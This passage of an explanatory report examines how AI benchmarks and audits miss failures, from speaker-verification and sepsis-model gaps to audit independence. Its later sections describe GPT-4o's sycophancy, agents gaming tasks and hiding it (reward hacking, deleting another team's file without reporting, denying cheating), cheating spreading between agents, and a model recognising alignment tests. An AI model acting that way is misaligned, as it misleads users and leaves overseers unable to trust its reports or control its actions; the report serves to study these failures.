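| Canadian men | 29 | 0.73 |
| Canadian women | 25 | 1.45 |
| Indian men | 15 | 1.22 |
| Indian women | 11 | 2.58 |
| Norwegian men | 13 | 2.57 |
| Irish women | 5 | 0.71 |

The difference between British men and women is the most reliable of these results because both groups are fairly large. The results for Indian women and Norwegian men are striking but come from only 11 and 13 people. The paper says that all women except American women did worse than average, but by its own figures the five Irish women did better than almost anyone, though that is too few speakers for the result to mean much.

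The paper also says that the model accepted the wrong person 13 times as often as average for Indian women. The published costs fit that number only if the comparison is with US men. The costs imply that the model accepted the wrong person about 0.1% of the time for US men and 1.4% for Indian women, which is still a serious difference for a security system.

Much of the gap comes from using one threshold for everyone. The model was less likely to turn away UK women than US men, but it was nearly eight times as likely to mistake one UK woman for another as one US man for another. Compared with the best threshold for each group, the shared threshold raised the combined error score by an average of 37% for groups of women and 9% for groups of men. Separate thresholds would help, but the software usually has no record of which group a speaker belongs to.

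Researchers in this field used to check for such differences. In a 2013 competition, all 12 systems did worse for women, with error rates 49% higher on average, and the organisers published the results for each sex. Hutiri and Ding found that this practice had largely disappeared after neural networks became the dominant method around 2016.

They didn't test any commercial products, so no company had to reply. They published their evaluation code as a free software library.

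### Sepsis prediction

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, a US hospital records software company, supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic stated in its information sheet that the model could tell a patient with sepsis from one without it at least 76% of the time. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5.

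Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they reported an AUC of 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so it would have missed roughly 1,800 cases.

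Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals assign these codes to get paid, so the codes are a poor guide to when a patient became ill, which matters a great deal for a model meant to warn doctors early.

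*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites later outside evaluations of the first model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figure was therefore realistic for some hospitals and far too high for others. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A reliable warning would be especially useful in those hospitals.

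Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the second learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. These changes address two of the main criticisms, which suggests that the outside tests influenced the new design, although Epic may have had other reasons.

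*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. This is much better than 0.63, though the patients were different. Results varied a lot between institutions, most patients who triggered an alert didn't have sepsis, and staff had to deal with a large number of alerts.

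A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model raises an alarm for 80% of them and for 15% of the others. It will raise 56 correct alarms and about 140 false ones, so only 29% of its alarms will be right. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so it can't show this problem. Hospitals need to know how many alarms staff will get and how many will be right, and the study advises them to test the model on their own patients.

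### Why weren't these failures already public?

The clearest example of a failure that benchmarks didn't measure is how poorly face systems worked on darker-skinned women. The older face benchmarks had no labels for skin type, and NIST hadn't tested faces from African countries. The companies may have run their own tests, but nothing they published shows that they did.

Nobody had measured the VoxCeleb gaps either, although the dataset already listed each speaker's sex and nationality. Anyone who entered the challenge could have calculated results for the larger groups in an afternoon, but researchers would have had to find more speakers to do the same for Indian women and the other small groups.

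Unrepresentative test data contributed to both cases, since most people in the benchmarks were lighter-skinned or American. Epic had a different problem. It had measured its model and given customers the result, but its definition of sepsis didn't match what doctors needed, and one figure couldn't describe the model's performance at hundreds of different hospitals.

Speech transcription is the most likely case of a failure that companies knew about and didn't publish. Google said it had been working on speech variation for years, which would have been hard without measuring some differences between speakers. But this doesn't show that Google or the other four companies had separate error rates for Black and white customers, since they may not have recorded customers' race. They had reason to check, because researchers had reported in 2017 that automatic captions made more mistakes for speakers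 of colour.

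## Why do outsiders find what developers miss?

Outsiders find failures mainly because they ask questions that developers had no reason to ask. Using different data and having no product to sell also help, but companies that ask the same questions find gaps too. Outsiders probably look more successful than they are, because they tend to publish the flaws they find, while companies can fix theirs quietly.

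### What gives outsiders an advantage?

The VoxCeleb audit is the best evidence that the question an evaluator asks matters. Hutiri and Ding used the benchmark's own recordings and public models, and found large gaps between groups just by calculating results for each one. Insiders can do this too. Google's researchers found that their wakeword detector did worse on children when they split its results by age.

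New data helps when a developer's test depends on a doubtful assumption. Epic had relied on billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, while the outside researchers did not use the codes alone. Some developers recognise this weakness in their own testing. Sensory, a Californian company that sells wakeword detectors, had always tested its technology in simulations. In a press release (Sensory, 2019), its chief executive, Todd Mozer, said he wanted tests from a source that "wasn't influenced by our data or testing methods". Simulations also leave out the microphone and casing of the finished product, which can change how well a detector works.

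The effects of new data and new questions are hard to separate because people usually collect new data to answer a new question. For example, Buolamwini and Gebru gathered portraits of politicians because they wanted to know how well systems performed on darker-skinned women, and existing test sets had so few of them.

IBM's response to that audit is the clearest sign that having a product to sell matters. When IBM ran its own version of the test, it got a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women than the auditors had, probably because it counted only the answers in which its software was most confident. But people with nothing to sell often overlook the same gaps. Hutchinson and colleagues found few results broken down by group in 200 conference papers, and many papers at such conferences come from universities.

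Academics also benefit from publishing flaws, because a striking failure makes a better paper than a test that finds no problem. This gives them a reason to spend months on a test that no company asked for, but it can also tempt them to overstate what they find. The incentive evidently isn't always enough, since nobody seems to have published even a simple comparison of how often smart speakers miss the wakeword for different groups.

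Some outsiders know where to look because the system failed them. Buolamwini, who is Black, has described how face-tracking software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology didn't detect her face until she put on a white mask. Developers get no such hint if the system always recognizes their face or voice. This is one weakness of the estimates Apple made from devices its own staff carried.

Belonging to the affected group isn't always necessary, though. The researchers who found the chest-drain problem in X-ray models needed to know how hospitals treat a collapsed lung. People with this kind of knowledge can also work inside the industry, as Gebru did at Microsoft when the face audit came out. These are only anecdotes, and we would need to compare many audit teams to learn how much difference belonging to the affected group makes.

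### Companies that looked for gaps themselves

Developers can find these failures, and some companies have produced good tests for them. Amazon's Dheram and colleagues looked for gaps between groups of speakers, using data from a voice assistant in use. They compared groups based on location and demographics with groups that software formed from similarities between voices. The automatic method needs no labels, so a company can apply it to far more customers than an outsider could recruit. They also reported ways to narrow the gaps, which fits the pattern of companies publishing problems along with a remedy.

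*Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) presents 170,413 recordings of music requests from 1,038 people in the United States. Sonos, which makes wireless speakers with their own voice assistant, released the recordings with researchers at Avignon University. The dataset includes each speaker's sex, age and dialect, and outsiders can use it for research.

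The first version of the dataset didn't include speakers' ethnicity, so Sonos couldn't compare racial groups. The company then recruited 50 white and 48 African American speakers. The odds that the system understood a request exactly were 1.59 times as high for the white speakers. The odds were also about three times as high for native speakers from each US region as for non-native speakers from Asia. If a system understands 90% of one group's requests (odds of 9 to 1), it understands 75% of requests from a group with a third of those odds (3 to 1).

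Sekkat and colleagues treated every recording as independent, although the speakers in the ethnicity comparison made about 150 each. If we apply the earlier correction for repeated recordings with a ρ of 0.1, the gap between white and African American speakers could be due to chance, but the gap for speakers from Asia is too large to be explained that way.

The team tested a public speech model from Meta that they had adapted with some of the new recordings, so the study did not show how well Sonos's own product works. Sonos published the gaps without a remedy, but they were in a system it didn't sell. Even so, the study is good evidence that a company can ask an outsider's question and pay for the data to answer it.

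### Is the pattern partly an illusion?

The public sees only published tests, and flaws make a test more likely to appear if an academic ran it and less likely if a company did. Suppose a share f of outside audits find a serious failure. If a is the chance that the auditors publish such a result and b is the chance that they publish a clean one, the share of published audits that report a failure is

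fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

Outsiders can seem better than companies at finding failures, even when both are equally skilled, if outsiders publish a larger share of the failures they find. If 20 of 100 outside audits find a failure, and the auditors publish 90% of the failures and 10% of the clean results, readers will see 18 failures and 8 clean results. About 69% of the published audits will report a failure, although only 20% of all the audits found one. If companies ran 100 equally good tests, found 20 failures and published 10% of them, readers would see 2, and outsiders would seem nine times as good at finding failures.

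These numbers are invented, because nobody knows how many audits researchers start and abandon. But some companies do fix problems without announcing them. Amazon may have done so with its Echo Dots, which activated less often when researchers repeated their television test three months later. Apple chose to write that its first "Hey Siri" recordings covered only people close to the microphone, which is how the public knows about it.

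Selective publication can also make gaps look bigger than they are. Suppose a detector misses 5% of wakewords from one group and 8% from another, and a team tests it with 140 independent recordings per group. The measured gap must reach about 6 percentage points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If teams publish only significant gaps, every published gap in this example will be at least about twice the true gap of 3 points.

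Selective publication is a good reason to doubt how often outsiders find what developers miss, but not to dismiss particular audits that used large enough samples. Chance can't explain the errors that Face++ made on darker-skinned women. The software was already on sale, so if its developers had found the problem, they had not fixed it.

### What can't outsiders do well?

An outsider can usually only give a device input and watch what it does. Koenecke and colleagues had to use public language models in place of the companies' own. They suspected that the training data included too few recordings of Black speakers, but someone with access to the data could have counted them. Outsiders also can't see a wakeword detector's score when it narrowly misses a word, so they can't easily tell whether a lower threshold would help.

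Keeping up with new versions is just as difficult. Schönherr and colleagues played 13 days of audio twice, which takes 26 days without a pause. If a company updated its detector every month, a new version would arrive almost as soon as the test ended. The problem is also serious for the most advanced AI models, which Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* as changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

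Companies can also afford much larger samples. Sonos hired another firm to find people to record and still had trouble recruiting children under 16. Small outside studies can reveal a failure as large as the one for dysarthria, but telling a 5% miss rate from an 8% one takes far more recordings. Companies can therefore find moderate gaps much more easily than outsiders can, and the public depends on companies to report them.

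Some tests carry legal risks. The German team had to break into an Echo to learn its decision thresholds. In the United States, such work can raise questions under laws against computer intrusion and breaking digital locks. Protections exist for good-faith security research, but a test for bias may not qualify. A company can also cut off a researcher's access without going to court. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying they had collected data without permission.

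### How a test house lost its independence

Outside testers can also lose their independence. Joe Murphy, who had worked at the product-testing company UL, saw an opening in 2017 for an independent company to test voice assistants, and founded Vocalize.ai. Sensory became a customer, and the two companies discussed sharing a testing studio, according to *Vocalize.ai Acquired by Sensory* (2019). Sensory bought Vocalize in February 2019.

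Vocalize's services included bias evaluations and comparisons of competing products, among them Sensory's. Sensory bought Vocalize and promised to run it as an independent division that would continue to serve the whole industry. It also offered its own clients discounts on Vocalize's tests.

In June 2026, Sensory was still citing an old Vocalize comparison of "Alexa" detectors in its marketing as an independent benchmark (Sensory, 2026). The company disclosed that it had used Vocalize's services before buying it, and said the results predated the purchase.

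The table shows false-reject rates for two detectors of the same size and for Snowboy, a larger open-source one. The article doesn't give the number of recordings, but all the published figures fit 40 attempts in each condition. The miss counts in brackets assume that number.

| Background sound | Sensory (250 KB) | Amazon (250 KB) | Snowboy (2 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% (0) | 3% (1) | 5% (2) |
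| Pink noise (a steady hiss) | 13% (5) | 15% (6) | 58% (23) |
| Babble | 3% (1) | 10% (4) | 18% (7) |
| Music | 8% (3) | 13% (5) | 45% (18) |
| All conditions | 5.6% (9) | 10% (16) | 31% (50) |

If the test had only 160 attempts per detector, Sensory missed 7 fewer than Amazon. That difference of 4.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points if the attempts were independent, so it's unclear which of the two is better, though both clearly beat Snowboy. Sensory offers the full reports on request, which would show how many people spoke and whether any were children or had an accent.

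The same article opens by claiming better results than Picovoice in independent speech-to-text benchmarks, but according to its table, those results come from Sensory's internal tests. Sensory used Picovoice's public method, which makes the results easier to check but doesn't make the tests independent.

### Proposals for access and legal protection

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked at how audits work in finance, environmental protection and health. They concluded that calls for more AI audits are unlikely to hold companies to account on their own, because a lot depends on who chooses the auditors, what the auditors can see and what happens after the audit. Their proposals include a national incident reporting system, which would help auditors decide what to examine, and a board to oversee the auditors.

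An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. AI audits are less standardised than pollution readings, but a company that picks and pays its auditor creates the same conflict of interest.

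Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) focused on people who find a flaw and have nowhere safe to report it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, they proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, with enough detail for the company to reproduce them. They also wanted companies to run disclosure programmes that cover more than security holes, and to offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Because the same flaw can affect several companies' models, they called for a shared way to pass reports to everyone concerned.

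The two sets of proposals solve different problems. A safe harbor protects someone who tests a product from the outside, but it doesn't give that person access to logs or training data. An oversight board could arrange that access for approved auditors, but a volunteer who notices that a device ignores people with a stutter would probably still need legal protection and a place to report the problem.

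Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed audit system could overlook the harms that affect people most and do more to protect AI companies than the public.

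Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers. Such a body could probably get better access than a university team, but the companies it tests would need to have little control over its budget and choice of tests.

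### The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have committed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September; "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: a company sets up controls for its most advanced models, an internal team checks them, an external auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding.

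The deadline for the auditors came later. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement of 3 December, in which the companies also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before the auditor has a minimum standard to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

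Some auditors of technology companies have asked for stricter rules. The chief executive of the audit firm Schellman sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, Fortune). In a commentary for Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that without rules, careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Both would gain from a market for accredited audits, but the experiment in Gujarat suggests their concern is justified.

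Independence from the companies doesn't guarantee public trust either. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI catastrophes. Evaluators with no financial stake in a product can still have strong views about which risks deserve attention.

The auditors under the accord also have a narrower task than the researchers who tested faces and voices. The auditors will assess controls on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The published commitments don't mention differences in how well a model works for different groups of people, so an auditor could approve every control without checking for such differences.

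Those commitments also don't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, and they don't specify what an auditor may disclose. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Unless a law or a later agreement changes this, an auditor's contract with the company will probably determine what it may tell the public.

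## Do benchmarks of language models and agents have the same gaps?

Benchmarks of general-purpose AI models have the same gaps as wakeword benchmarks, but the gaps are harder to close for two reasons. Sometimes a failure raises the score, as when a model earns good ratings by flattering people or passes a task by cheating. People also use these models for almost anything, so nobody can list all the users and conditions to test.

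Most of these systems are text-predicting language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running commands on a computer.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post about the problem.

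Before release, OpenAI ran the update on test sets for skills such as maths and coding, ran safety evaluations, had its own experts talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy. The test set results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

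OpenAI's own testers were the first to sense a problem, but the public identified it clearly before they did. *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (Constellation Research, 2025) describes how users noticed the excessive flattery soon after the release. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

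The user trial was badly suited to catching this problem because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also added those ratings to the rewards it used to train the update. The company thinks this, combined with other changes that had each looked harmless, probably pushed the model towards flattery. The same kind of rating then counted in favour of releasing the model.

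Researchers already knew how to measure sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants. It also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, which is a good reason not to rely on ratings. Many of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

A Stanford team had tested GPT-4o two months before the update. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked it and two other models maths and medical questions, then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of all cases the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

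OpenAI had research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't made that research part of its release process. The missing metric was therefore mostly an organisational failure. After the rollback, the company said it would add sycophancy tests and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good.

### Prejudice against a dialect

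Researchers usually test a language model for racial prejudice by naming a group and seeing what the model writes about it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models short texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race.

Linguists had used a similar method on people since the 1960s, playing them recordings of one speaker using two languages or accents. With a language model, the researcher can compare probabilities directly. For each adjective, the team averaged this quantity over all the pairs of texts:

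ln [ p(adjective | African American English) / p(adjective | standard English) ]

A positive average means the model links the adjective more strongly to African American English. For example, if a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the African American English version of a text and 0.1% after the other version, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 explicitly about Black people, it mostly chose flattering words such as "intelligent". When they gave it text in the dialect without mentioning race, it chose words such as "aggressive" and "rude". The stereotypes that the tested models attached to the dialect were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded from Americans in similar experiments.

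The dialect also changed the models' decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In invented criminal trials, where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In invented murder trials, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

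No court decides cases this way, and a model that has to choose with almost no information may give a small cue too much weight. The experiment therefore gives a poor estimate of how much harm a deployed system would do, but it is much better evidence that the usual tests miss hidden prejudice. Larger models and models trained with human feedback showed less open prejudice but no less hidden prejudice, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was going away.

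The newest model in the study was GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the figures don't describe today's models. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models, comparing seven regional dialects with standard German, and found negative associations in every model. In this study, though, the models showed more bias when the researchers described someone as a dialect speaker than when they showed the dialect itself. A test that names the group would have caught this bias if it had included dialect speakers.

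Testing a text model for dialect bias is much cheaper than testing a wakeword detector, because nobody has to recruit and record speakers. A research team can run the same pairs of texts through each new model. The main obstacle is that some companies don't let outsiders see the model's probabilities, so the team has to ask those models the same question many times and count the answers.

### When models with equal scores do unequal work

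Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were much further apart when Epoch tested them on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

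*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the grading in an earlier round, with tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and the score is the share that the model meets. At 100%, Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the round had 11 tasks and that the predecessors of these two models both scored 65%.

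Benchmarks with fixed answers rarely catch some of the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's charts and still produced one too cluttered to read.

A score of 65% doesn't mean a model could do 65% of the job, because a single serious mistake can make the whole piece of work unusable. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). If it meets each one 65% of the time, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time.

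This may help explain why agents score so low when graders judge a whole project at once. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance jobs, such as architecture and video editing, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, about six times the earlier rate but still low.

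Epoch's test has gaps too. It covers one employer, whose work is unusual, and its 11 tasks are too few for a precise average. If the difference in score between two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks (an invented figure), the margin of error on the average difference would be about 13 points. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This keeps the test difficult, but the average then understates how much of the staff's work AI can do.

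Other tests of professional work give a different ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, though it rates the model poorly on software engineering. A company choosing a model would learn more from a small test on its own work than from either ranking.

Averaging hides differences between tasks, just as it hides differences between speaker groups. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who relied on the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

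### Agents that cheat

Most agent benchmarks score only whether the agent completed the task, not how. Finding the answer key, which researchers call reward hacking, earns an agent the same score as solving the problem.

In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test counts as cheating tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

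The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
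| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer is a poor predictor of a model's result. A more capable model can behave worse. Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks but cheated about five times as often in Gray Swan's.

The small differences at the top of the table may disappear in new situations. By the rule of three, a model that never cheated in 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to about 12% of scenarios of the same kind. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by the small number of scenarios.

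Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The company also has a commercial interest in the field. Its tracker includes results for a version of an Nvidia model under Gray Swan's own Cygnet brand.

Another study shows how much cheating can inflate an ordinary success score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks by the security company Dreadnode. The auditors examined all 1,518 attempts individually. With the normal instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. The honest success rate was therefore

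41.5% × (1 − 0.371) = 26.1%

An earlier audit had found cheating in only 3.4% of successful attempts. The models were different, but a gap that wide suggests the result also depends on how thoroughly the auditors look. Both human inspectors and AI judges can miss cheating. To get around this, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a loophole in each task so that software can detect when an agent uses it.

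Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four cases a stricter prompt led to more cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar result with five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

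Tests with a single agent also leave out the influence of other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents in total. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When that cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A company that runs agents in teams therefore can't rely on a cheating rate measured on agents working alone.

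It's less clear how well cheating on harmless tasks predicts behavior on dangerous ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such a model would also be a worry when the stakes are higher. Some support comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study, cited by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But Gray Swan's scenarios measure cheating on ordinary tasks, and a low rate there doesn't show that a model is safe with a bank's systems.

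### Why no list of uses is complete

A wakeword detector does one task, so a careful team could list most of the conditions that matter. Listing them is harder for a language model, which might be used to write a contract or advise a grieving person, and whose uses change after release. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Even a good list from 2024 would have left this use out.

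Even an incomplete list of combinations to test soon becomes too long. Twenty kinds of task, 20 languages or dialects and 10 groups of users make 4,000 combinations. Telling a failure rate of 5% from one of 15% takes roughly 140 attempts per combination, or 560,000 answers in total. A computer can produce those quickly, but grading them at five minutes each would take a person about 47,000 hours, or 26 years of full-time work.

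AI graders would be faster, but they have their own biases. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for open-ended work, which has no fixed answers.

Adding more questions also helps less than it seems. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. A single factor accounted for about 95% of the variation in 10 models' scores, so most of the tasks measured much the same thing. In four of the benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge, and in another, more than 95% tested analysis. Benchmarks with several metrics can cover more, but only if the metrics capture different kinds of failure.

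Berriche and colleagues also found that a low score can result from a flaw in the test. One benchmark stopped a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 wrote out its reasoning before answering, so its output was cut off before it reached an answer. Fixing this and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Comparisons based on the original score would have reflected how the test software handled the models' output.

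Rapid progress makes all of this harder. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tracks how well they can do AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Would the tests detect a problem?

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use, which a wakeword detector can't do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, although the finding doesn't show that the model changed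 its behaviour.

In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined whether Anthropic's tests could be trusted to find a serious problem. Anthropic had claimed in the risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

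METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

The value of a clean test result depends on how likely the test is to catch a problem that exists. Suppose the chance of a problem is p before the test, the test catches a real problem with probability d, and it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a problem is

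p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p at 10% and a test that catches 90% of problems (d = 90%), a clean result lowers the chance of a problem to about 1%. If the test catches only 30%, a clean result lowers it only to about 7%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable value of d for a test of misalignment. A model that recognises the test and behaves better because of it would lower d.

METR judged that the conclusion depended mostly on the models' limited capabilities, which means it may not last. A more capable model could score just as well on the same tests and be more dangerous, so Anthropic would need better tests to support the same claim.

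In this review, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that a reader with only the published report couldn't have reached.

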